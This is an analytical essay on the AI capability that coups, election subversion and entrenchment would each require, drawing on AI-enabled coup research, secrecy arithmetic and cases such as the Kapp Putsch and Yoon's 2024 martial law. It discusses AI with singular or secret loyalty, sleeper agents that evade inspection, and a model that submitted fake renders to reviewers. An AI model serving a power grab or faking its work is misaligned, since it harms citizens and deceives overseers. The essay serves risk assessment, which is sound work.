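# What coups, election subversion and entrenchment in office would each require of AI

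## The three routes to power and the levels of AI

People who take or keep political power illegitimately mostly do it in one of three ways. They overthrow the government by force, they corrupt the election that would have put someone else in office, or they already hold an office and do away with whatever could remove them from it. Each way depends on the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow the plotters or at least stay in barracks, clerks have to sign false returns, police have to keep arresting people year after year, and any of them can refuse. Artificial intelligence (AI) could do some of this work, but how much, and how capable it would have to be, varies a good deal among the three.

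### The routes

In a military coup, people within the armed forces or the state illegally remove a government by force or the threat of force. In Greece on 21 April 1967, army officers led by Colonel Georgios Papadopoulos sent tanks into Athens, arrested the leading politicians and cancelled the election due the following month.

In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally seizes extra powers. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte did this in France on 2 December 1851. The constitution barred the president from a second consecutive term, so Bonaparte sent troops into Paris and dissolved the National Assembly. He became emperor a year later. Like any coup, a self-coup needs soldiers to carry it out. But it gives the leader more time in office, so its effects belong with entrenchment.

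Election subversion means changing who wins, or whom the authorities declare the winner, by manipulating voters, election rules, voter registration lists, vote counting or certification (the formal act that makes a result official). In Liberia's 1927 presidential election, for example, officials credited the incumbent, Charles King, with more than 200,000 votes, though the country had about 15,000 registered voters.

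Entrenchment is slower. Over years or decades, an incumbent removes any realistic chance of being replaced. Many of the steps can be legal at the time, which makes it hard to say when entrenchment began. Alfredo Stroessner took power in Paraguay in 1954 and won eight elections in a row, for most of that time under a state of siege that the government kept renewing. He fell in 1989, when a general who had been a close ally turned the army against the regime.

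Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, note that heads of state have always relied on a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom could mount a challenge. They argue that loyal AI systems could weaken or replace that coalition. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours goes further, worrying that a small group with a large AI workforce could seize a government with no human helpers. Whether that is plausible depends on what human helpers would otherwise do.

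### Five kinds of work

Their work falls into five functions. Planning is deciding who does what and when, and guessing how opponents will respond. Persuasion is getting people to act, or to stand aside. Surveillance is finding out what others are doing and intend to do. Administration is running offices, records and payments day to day. Enforcement is making people comply by force or the threat of it.

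| Function | Military coup | Election subversion | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plotters choose their moment and estimate how the rest of the army will react. | Organisers work out where a result is close and who has the power to alter it. | The incumbent decides, years ahead, which rivals and institutions to weaken. |
| Persuasion | Plotters win over some commanders and convince others that resistance is pointless. | Campaigners mislead voters or discourage them, and officials come to accept a false result. | Propaganda keeps citizens quiet, and promises keep allies loyal. |
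| Surveillance | Plotters learn who would resist, while the government looks for plotters. | Organisers learn how groups of people will vote and who is watching the count. | Police identify dissidents, and the leader looks for disloyalty among officials. |
| Administration | The new rulers keep ministries, banks and broadcasting running. | Staff maintain the rolls, count the ballots and certify the totals. | Civil servants collect taxes and pay the people on whom the regime rests. |
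| Enforcement | Soldiers hold key buildings and detain ministers. | Police or gangs intimidate voters, and security forces deal with protests afterwards. | Police and soldiers break up opposition and imprison its leaders. |

In principle, software could do much of the work in the first four functions, because a person could do it at a computer. Enforcement is different because it requires physical presence. An AI system can tell a police force whom to arrest, but making the arrest takes officers or robots. Persuasion may also depend on a person. Writing a convincing message is desk work, but a colonel may care less about the quality of the argument than about whether it comes from someone they have known for twenty years.

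### Human-level and superhuman

Roughly human-level AI does most cognitive work about as well as a competent professional, and can run in many copies at low cost. Superhuman AI clearly surpasses the best human experts at a particular function, such as surveillance or persuasion. A system can be superhuman at one function and mediocre at another, so it makes little sense to call it superhuman without naming the function.

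The number of copies of an AI matters as much as its competence. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours points out, and a human workforce of that size has to believe that its work is good, or at least acceptable. A hundred thousand copies of a merely competent AI clerk would not be superhuman, but they could remove the need to convince a hundred thousand human clerks.

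Published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) set the bar higher than "competent professional". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines AGI as performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work one can do on a computer. Mollick judges that Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, "almost" meets this standard. Both definitions leave out physical work, and Mollick's also leaves out dealing with other people. These exclusions are sensible for most purposes, but they are a serious omission when assessing a coup, which consists largely of dealing with other people and occupying buildings.

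AI systems do not have a single level of ability, so one number on one scale cannot describe what each route requires. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, calls their abilities "jagged", meaning uneven compared with people's. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent (a system that acts over many steps towards a goal) completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mostly uses software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR expects a single system's time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

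Skill on a test also differs from usefulness inside an institution. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. AI performance on these tasks is fairly compared with that of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the background. Agents did substantially worse when METR graded their work as a whole instead of only running automatic checks. Few kinds of office work are less like a self-contained software task than the work of an army staff or an election office.

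Conspirators would also need AI to be more reliable than software developers do. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful for writing software, because a test catches the failure and the agent tries again. Conspirators often get only one attempt, and a single bad message to the wrong officer can expose everyone. They would want to know the time horizon at 99% reliability, which METR does not report because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

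### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has progressed very fast on long tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) sets out new measurements that METR published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. As recently as May, METR warned that its older set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

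Models did poorly on the work in the same update that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation takes some planning, because one has to decide what is worth finding out and foresee what could go wrong. It resembles the planning a plotter would need more than debugging does, though still not closely.

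Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its staff's regular work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65% of the grading criteria on average in October 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, including the two strongest on Epoch's general capability index. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

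AI's abilities can vary widely within a single field, such as coding. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents at OpenAI now finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and handle 79% of checks on training runs, but they fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (the software that runs a trained model). OpenAI had announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

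On questions about the wider world, AI comes closest to the best people in forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie; in the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding more forecasters did not make up for weaker ones. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate test, ForecastBench, on which AI agents probably now match skilled forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. Good forecasts would help someone plan a seizure of power, but the planner would also have to influence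 how a garrison reacts, and predicting its reaction is only part of that.

AI does much worse on whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work each, and human reviewers decide whether a paying client would accept the result. Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 16.1% of projects in July 2026, up from a best score of 2.5% in October 2025, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. That is rapid improvement, but more than four-fifths of the projects still failed. Newer models have come out since.

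Benchmarks can overstate how long a task AI can handle inside an institution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam notes several objections to the comparison, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be further ahead. Even if those objections shrink the gap several times over, a week-long horizon on a benchmark would still correspond to at most a day or two inside a company.

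By the definition above, AI in December 2026 has roughly reached the human level in forecasting and much self-contained technical work, but not in open-ended planning or in doing most jobs from beginning to end.

### Why the level matters

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its operators intend. It gets harder as systems become more capable, mainly because the people supervising them find their work harder to check. An experienced officer can read a human-level system's plan and see where it is foolish or serves some other purpose. A superhuman plan is by definition better than anything the best experts could produce, so the officer may have to take it on trust.

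This is why the order of events matters. If a route needs only roughly human-level AI, people could attempt it while the systems are still weak enough for them to supervise, without anyone first solving the hardest part of alignment. For a route that needs superhuman AI, someone must solve alignment beforehand, or the plotters risk losing control of the AI. 80,000 Hours describes a possible case of each. In an automated military coup, a group uses its control of military AI systems, which need not be brilliant, to seize a country. With an "overwhelming cognitive advantage", a group might prevail through superhuman strategy and persuasion, which assumes an AI that is far more capable than its users and still does what they want.

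Unsolved alignment therefore offers only partial and temporary protection. Solving alignment would make superhuman systems safe for whoever operates them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accordingly lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from AI that escapes control. It also warns that some challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, so they can't be left for it to solve.

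Human-level systems are not fully trustworthy either. In a 3D modelling project from the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted fake rendered images, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. AI reviewers were bad at this sort of checking and overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold, 新智元 reports. Plotters who relied on AI to check AI would have the same problem, with more at stake. Whether a system would obey an illegal order is a separate question.

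Nobody knows how long the human-level stage will last. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, found capabilities advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Also in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that methods for understanding and monitoring models may not keep up, and called on AI companies to agree on a limit to development, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026) in the Taiwanese daily 自由時報. Naam thinks the slower growth inside companies points to a much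 longer wait. The evidence does not settle the question, and a forecast that extends one company's recent speed-up for another year deserves considerable caution.

The length of that stage matters more for some routes than for others. A coup takes days, so it could happen within even a short period of human-level AI, provided the preparations did too. Entrenchment takes years, so a ruler who began it with human-level AI might well have to decide before finishing whether to hand the work to systems that nobody in the government could supervise.

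## How to judge what a route demands of AI

Long before AI existed, people carried out coups, stole elections and held on to office for decades, so none of these routes strictly requires it. AI might change how many willing people are needed, and whether an attempt could succeed in countries where it would now fail. An estimate of the AI capability a route requires is therefore meaningless without a stated assumption about how much human help is available. For example, roughly human-level AI might be enough for a general who already has three loyal brigades but useless to a colonel with thirty supporters.

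### The assessment in order

An assessor can work through five questions.

1. What work does the route involve? Split it into planning, persuasion, surveillance, administration and enforcement, because AI may do one of these well and another badly.
2. How many people does each function need today, and which of them can refuse? What counts is refusal that hurts. A guard whom a sergeant can replace in an hour has little power to refuse, while a judge whose signature the law requires has a lot. Include the people AI itself brings in, such as the technicians who run it and the company that supplies it.
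3. Must AI assist, replace or outmatch? An assistant can make mistakes, because somebody corrects them. A replacement has to do the job without that person. To outmatch opponents, AI has to do the job better than they can counter.
4. What does the route need besides capability? An institution may have to deploy the AI, which means giving it accounts, data and authority. People may have to trust it enough to act on what it tells them. Some work also needs a body.
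5. Which requirement would still stop the route if the plotters met all the others? That is the binding constraint.

The Kapp Putsch is a useful test case. On 13 March 1920 a brigade of right-wing troops marched into Berlin. The army's commanders mostly declined to fight them, the government fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor. Enforcement had gone almost perfectly, but senior civil servants refused to take Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to release money, and a general strike cut off much of Berlin's water, electricity and transport. Kapp gave up after four days.

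Suppose Kapp had had roughly human-level AI. His coup failed at administration, where millions of people could refuse to work, hardly any of them conspirators. AI would have had to replace these people rather than assist them, because they were on strike. Competent AI clerks could have done much of the ministries' paperwork. They could not have paid anyone unless the bank had already let AI make payments and take orders from a new chancellor. They also could not have run the railways and waterworks, where the strikers' work was largely physical. The lack of physical labour would have been the main obstacle, followed closely by access to the bank. A superhumanly persuasive AI might have talked the strikers back to work, but that is a different and much harder requirement.

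An assessor who has identified the constraint on a route knows what to watch. Kapp, for example, would have gained a good deal from an automated waterworks but little from AI that scored better on reasoning tests. What a route demands of AI also varies by country and decade, because some states have automated far more of their utilities and payments than others.

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) gives a similar example from Ghana. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how societies might handle very rapid AI progress, argues that Ghana could function well only if the rest of society cooperated. He adds that sufficiently powerful AI might replace people who refused to cooperate.

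### Doing a job and beating an opponent

Some demands on AI are absolute, meaning that it can either do the job, such as paying an army on time, or it can't. Other demands are relative, because an opponent is trying to prevent the job and may have AI too. Stead and Hobbs include such resistance in their definition of power, which is the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, "including over the resistance of others". A single function can involve both kinds of demand. Reading every letter posted in a country is an absolute demand, but if dissidents use AI to disguise what they write, the censors need a system good enough to see through the disguise.

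*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) compares defenders to police, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can now find a huge range of flaws in important software, so developers have to use AI to find and patch them fast enough. Cotra thinks the same could happen with fraud, propaganda and drones.

Once AI is capable enough to meet an absolute demand, it stays capable enough, but a relative demand depends on the opponent's AI and can rise suddenly. A mediocre system may be ample against an opponent who has no AI, while even superhuman AI may be too weak if the opponent's is just as good. In June 2026 Cotra observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of each other in capabilities. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, a three-month lead lets a system handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, which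 is an advantage but hardly an overwhelming one. In an intelligence explosion, with AI rapidly building better AI, the same lead could give a much larger advantage.

But most of the people who would resist a coup or a stolen election are officials, judges, journalists and junior officers who don't work at AI companies. They may have little or no AI, or may not be allowed to use it at work. Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that there would be significant gaps in capability and lags in deployment even without a massive intelligence explosion. A fairly small set of actors would then have much bigger AI workforces than everyone else. In that case, plotters could outmatch their opponents with only human-level AI. An assessor should therefore find out what AI the defenders actually use, rather than what they could buy.

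### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose n people take part in a plot and each independently exposes it with probability p. Each person keeps quiet with probability 1 − p, so all n do with probability (1 − p)^n. The table gives the chance that the plot stays hidden for three values of n and three values of p. The values of p are illustrative, as nobody has measured p for real plots.

| Participants | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 |
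|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |

When p is small, the result is very close to e^(−pn), so it depends almost entirely on the product of p and n. Cutting the number of participants by nine-tenths therefore protects secrecy about as much as making each participant ten times less likely to talk.

This is why removing participants can matter more than superhuman skill. The plot of 1,000 people with p at 0.001 stays hidden 37% of the time. An AI persuasive enough to halve everyone's chance of talking would raise that to 61%, but this would be very hard to do because the people most likely to talk are the hardest to persuade. An AI that replaced 900 participants, doing their routine work no better than they did, would raise it to 90%.

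That comparison assumes the AI is perfectly discreet, but an AI could refuse, report the plot or leave records that somebody reads. Copies of one model also share their training, so they are likely to obey or refuse together. If they refuse, the plotter may lose the entire workforce at once, whereas losing one human clerk would leave 899 others.

The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that participants decide independently whether to talk. People in a plot know each other, share grievances and hear the same rumours. Suppose there is an even chance that the army is so hostile to the government that nobody would talk, and an even chance that each participant would talk with probability 0.002. The average probability is still 0.001, but a plot of 1,000 now stays hidden 57% of the time instead of 37%. Shared attitudes make a large plot easier to hide than it would be if participants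 decided independently. They also make its collapse more sudden, because once one officer defects, others may hurry to do the same before they are arrested.

The chance that a person talks, p, also varies from person to person. Plotters usually recruit the people they trust most first, so the thousandth recruit is a bigger risk than the tenth, and a smaller plot can leave out the riskiest people. But if one indispensable person has a 50% chance of talking, the plot has at most a 50% chance of staying secret, however many dependable clerks AI replaces. The risk also grows with time. If p is the chance that a person talks in any one month, ten people who plot for a hundred months run the same risk as 1,000 people who plot for one.

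The formula fits only where being exposed once would end the attempt, as is often true before a coup. Much of entrenchment happens in the open. A ruler with 10,000 police can lose 500 of them and carry on, so the useful figures are the share who refuse and how quickly the ruler can replace them. Election fraud could fit either pattern. It may depend on secrecy, but the officials who announced Liberia's 1927 result can't have been relying on it.

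### What published estimates assume

Much of the best-known work on AI and seizures of power assumes AI well above the human level. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers systems that surpass top human experts in the areas that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. The paper makes this comparison per unit of computation, so its systems would be cheap to run as well as expert. It also assumes that AI can do physical work, through robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar calculate that if such systems were as efficient as the human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each copy might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day.

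Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce obeys one person or a small group. A leader has to earn the allegiance of human staff and keep earning it, but could have this loyalty built in. It need not be secret. A head of state might openly insist that government AI put presidential orders first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal.
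- Secret loyalty means that AI systems appear to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing the interests of one person or group, much as a spy does. A company's chief executive could have one generation of AI systems build the loyalty into the next.
- Exclusive access means that a few people can use powerful capabilities, such as superhuman strategic planning or cyber offence, that nobody else has.

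From these they derive several paths to power, some through robot armies and others through a leader's control of the executive.

Forethought argued in April 2025 that all three risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than the systems of the time. But the three demand quite different things of AI. Singular loyalty requires AI that can replace people. A loyal AI clerk has to be good enough to do a clerk's job, and being better than the best clerk in the country adds little. Exclusive access is valuable only for the capabilities other people lack, so what it requires depends on the AI they have.

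Secret loyalty has to survive inspection, so the capability it requires depends on how good the inspectors are. Researchers have already built proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Forethought expects detection to be especially difficult if an AI developer is far ahead of the bodies that oversee it. Both kinds of loyalty also depend on governments and armies deploying the systems. Superhuman AI would be enough for all the dangers Forethought describes, but the argument about loyal workforces doesn't obviously depend on it.

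80,000 Hours also assumes highly capable AI. Its argument relies on the widely held view that within a decade the leading AI projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems that think many times faster than people.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article in Forethought's newsletter of 26 November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government is well placed to notice the company's growing power and strong enough to stop it. The ranges are wide, and nonplus describes the figures as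 a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates.

These numbers don't show what human-level AI could do. The 23% is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century, so it doesn't cover a world that stops at human-level AI. It is also conditional on someone solving alignment, which rules out an AI that disobeys. And the outcome it measures, control of humanity's future, is far larger than a coup. A general who used competent AI clerks to hold a mid-sized country for thirty years would not count toward the 23%. The reason for the low figure for companies still applies, because a government that has an army and can see a rival coming is an obstacle at any level of AI. It is probably a bigger one if the rival's AI is merely competent.

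Some argue that coups and lasting dictatorship require much less than superintelligence, perhaps not even AGI, because mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted internal security all require weaker AI than a system that could wipe out humanity. That is very likely true, and Stroessner's nearly 35 years in power without any AI support it. But "weaker than superintelligence" covers everything from a spam filter to a system slightly better than the best human experts, so the argument doesn't show how capable the AI must be. It also groups together technologies that face very different obstacles. Existing software can largely handle reading intercepted messages, while an armed force without soldiers needs factories as well as capable AI.

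Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give another reason to consider AI short of superintelligence. They argue that people could eventually lose their influence over society even if AI improves only incrementally and nobody coordinates to seize power. In their view, economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation, and that need shrinks as machines become more competitive than people. This resembles the arithmetic of refusal on the scale of a whole society, as fewer and fewer institutions depend on anyone's consent. The machines they have in mind need not be superhuman at any single skill, but they compete with people in almost all social functions, including decision-making, art and companionship. Models that failed more than four-fifths of freelance projects in July 2026 did not have that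 range.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern outcomes of different sizes. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stayed at its then current level forever, extreme concentration of power would not be much of a concern, but moderate concentration, of a kind that has occurred before, still would be. A military coup in one country, or a president who never leaves office, falls well within that historical range. One can consistently think that a handful of people would need superintelligence to control the world and that much weaker AI could make an ordinary coup easier.

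### Common errors

Procurement contracts and access rules are often better evidence of deployed capability than benchmark scores. A model that answers every question about election law correctly may still have no access to any election office's systems. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with internal work suggests that the gap between scores and deployed capability can be wide even inside the companies that build AI. Most armies and ministries are probably slower to change than those companies.

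A test score can also understate what a model can do. James Tillman, writing for Forethought in November 2026, points out that some models now keep improving on a task as they use more computation, even far beyond the amounts used in training. Early reasoning models probably stopped improving at around those amounts. A laboratory that tests a newer model with modest computation may therefore miss capabilities that a government could get from the same model with a thousand times as much. Tillman thinks this makes it significantly harder to rule out dangerous capabilities. The effect is likely to be strongest where a system can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and hacking. Extra computation should help less for now with a plan for winning over a garrison, because it is much harder to tell whether a half-finished plan has improved. Tillman expects that to change as AI gets better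 at noticing subtle progress.

An AI that can carry out a dangerous step may still be unable to tell whether the step is worth taking. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) describes models that perform very well on narrow, checkable tasks such as hacking but cannot judge how an action serves a broader plan. The paper is about AI that seeks power for itself, but people who relied on such a model for strategy would have much the same problem, and could do serious damage in an attempt that had no chance of success. An assessor who asks only whether a route could succeed will miss these attempts, so they need a separate estimate.

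Automating tasks doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people involved. If AI does 90% of the work of 1,000 officials but all of them keep their posts, they can still see what the office is doing and refuse to take part. With p at 0.001, the chance of secrecy stays at 37%. It rises to 90% only if the office keeps 900 of them away from the work, and it is hard to dismiss that many officials without raising questions. Staff numbers and access lists are therefore a better guide to this risk than how much AI an office uses.

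## Military coups carried out by human soldiers

AI could reduce the staff needed to organize a coup, but as long as people carry the weapons, the outcome still depends on what soldiers do over a few hours. Most of them learn of the coup only after it has begun. They can't easily find out what other units are doing, and they may be imprisoned or killed if they back the losing side.

### Why officers take sides

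Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* treats a coup much like a battle, which the side with better secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactics should win. The political scientist Naunihal Singh disagrees, pointing out in *Seizing Power* (2014) that both sides belong to the same country and want to govern it afterwards. They are therefore reluctant to use much force, and the losing side usually surrenders or flees. Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) sets out both positions and tests Singh's against further cases.

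Singh interviewed officers in Ghana who had taken sides in several coups. Most said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They were thinking of themselves and their soldiers, so they joined whichever side seemed more likely to win. This makes a coup a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

Suppose an officer thinks the coup will win with probability q. Joining a coup that wins is worth 1, and joining one that fails is worth −4. Staying loyal is worth −1 if the coup wins and 0 if it fails. The expected value of joining is then q − 4(1 − q) and that of staying loyal is −q, so the officer should join if q is above two-thirds. Now suppose joining is worth one point more to an officer who likes the plotters and one point less to an officer who dislikes them. The first should join if q is above one-half,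 and the second if q is above five-sixths. These values are invented, but many others give the same pattern: even the coup's opponents join if nearly everyone expects it to win, and even its supporters stay loyal if most expect it to fail.

Whether an officer backs a coup depends on what he expects the other officers to do, so an expectation that they will stay obedient can sustain itself, and so can an expectation that they will join. Soldiers who hate a government may go on arresting its enemies because they expect their colleagues to do the same. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a tenth of an army can overturn this obedience by convincing the rest that power has already changed hands. This would not work if two-thirds of the army were loyal to the government and knew this about each other.

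Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces part of Singh's argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Common knowledge explains why plotters have traditionally wanted the radio station. An officer who hears a broadcast learns that the plotters claim to have won and, unlike an officer who gets a private phone call, also learns that every other officer has heard the claim. If nobody contradicts it, the silence makes it more believable.

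Singh also finds that coups led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed. Senior generals have connections and influence over what other officers hear, so they can make the outcome look decided. A reviewer in Australian Outlook objects that higher rank may simply bring more troops and weapons. *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* (Aslan, 2020) compares four such coups. The one in 1960 succeeded, and those in 1962, 1963 and 2016 failed. Aslan concludes that they support the coordination account, but four cases from one country are weak evidence.

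Orbach accepts the core of the theory but not Singh's view that ideology and civilians hardly matter. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. After the emperor ordered the army to put down the uprising, officers who believed he was divine could not support the rebels or expect anyone else to. Singh's statistics start in 1950 and so exclude this case, and seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana.

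Ideology in this example works partly through expectations. If officers assume their colleagues will defend the constitution, a plotter's claim to have the army's backing sounds false to them. Forethought gives much the same reason why military coups are rare in mature democracies.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011) published a list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and have updated it since. They count illegal, open attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and they treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Kapp held power for four days, so his attempt would count as a failure. A self-coup such as South Korea's does not fit the definition because the sitting executive carries it out.

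*Coups and regimes* reports 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, based on Powell and Thyne's figures. That total seems to date from 2024. In late 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and tried but failed to do so in Benin. Powell and Thyne have also tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. The total should now be about 495, but they have announced substantial revisions.

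The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses broader criteria and starts in 1945. By early 2026 it had recorded 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Plotters succeeded in 54% of the coups they launched but in only 41% of all recorded cases. The true share of plots that succeed is lower, since some conspiracies leave no record. Plotters have recently done better in Africa, where allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successes and five failures between 2020 and December 2025.

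*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) argues that the observed success rate of coups, near one-half, reflects the risk plotters are willing to take and tells us little about how strong governments are. Plotters choose when to move, and they move as soon as their chances justify the risk. If success would bring a gain G and failure a loss L, an attempt is worth making once the probability of success passes L/(G + L), which is about one-half when G and L are about equal. This is a reason to doubt that the observed rate means plotters have a lot of room to improve and that AI could help them do it. Capozza notes that the rate has barely moved even as attempts have become much rarer, and that it is highest for the plotters with the least firepower. The latter finding also counts against a purely military reading of Singh's results on rank.

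If Capozza is right, an AI that improved every plotter's prospects would mostly produce more attempts, and each would still succeed about half the time. But some plotters attempt a coup because they overestimate their chances. More accurate forecasts from AI could prevent some of these hopeless attempts and so raise the success rate. Assessors should therefore track the number of attempts as well as the success rate, since a stable success rate would not show that AI has made no difference.

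### Forces built to block a coup

Rulers have long tried to make coordination harder for plotters. The most common form of coup-proofing is counterbalancing, or dividing the security forces so that none can act alone. A ruler might keep a presidential guard or an armed police force outside the army's chain of command. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that such forces make coup attempts more likely to fail, but that creating a new one raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, because the army sees it as a rival. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from this danger of retaliation and from recent research suggesting that a ruler's timing is essential.

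Counterbalancing makes sense under either theory. Luttwak's theory treats the guard as another unit to defeat, while Singh's treats it as a group the plotters cannot speak for. If they announce that the armed forces have taken over while the guard is visibly still fighting, officers across the country will know that the announcement is false. In December 2025, a group of soldiers in Benin declared that they had taken power, but the presidential guard resisted, regional partners intervened, and the plotters were arrested, according to allAfrica's *How Africa Can Halt the 'New Wave' of Coups* (2025). The Nigerian Air Force took part, according to ADF Magazine, and the plotters could not have removed that obstacle with an announcement inside Benin.

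### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempted self-coup is hard to reconcile with Singh's finding on rank, because he gave the orders as president. It happened in a rich country with good communications, so it is more relevant to AI than most coups of the last century.

Yoon's preparations began well before the night he declared martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that an appeal court found he had approved drone flights into North Korea to create the conditions for it. The flights were meant to provoke the North into a response that would serve as a pretext.

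Yoon declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December. Shortly beforehand, he had called 11 members of the Cabinet to his office. Several of them later testified that he told them of the decision rather than asking for their views (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Nine other members got no call, or got one too late. Prosecutors later counted about 1,600 soldiers (well under 1% of the armed forces) and 3,100 police in the operation. A court found that the soldiers' commanders sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission and organised teams to arrest politicians (The Korea Times, 2026, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*).

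South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. The outcome therefore depended on whether the members could meet, and several officers delayed or held back the forces sent to stop them. The officer who controlled the airspace over central Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would explain the flight. The special forces' commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon told him to break down the door and bring the members out, which Yoon disputes. Kwak's troops did not do so. A colonel in the capital's garrison testified that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

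Members got past the soldiers and police, some by climbing the fence, while crowds gathered outside and people across the country watched live. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at around 4:30 a.m., about six hours after declaring it.

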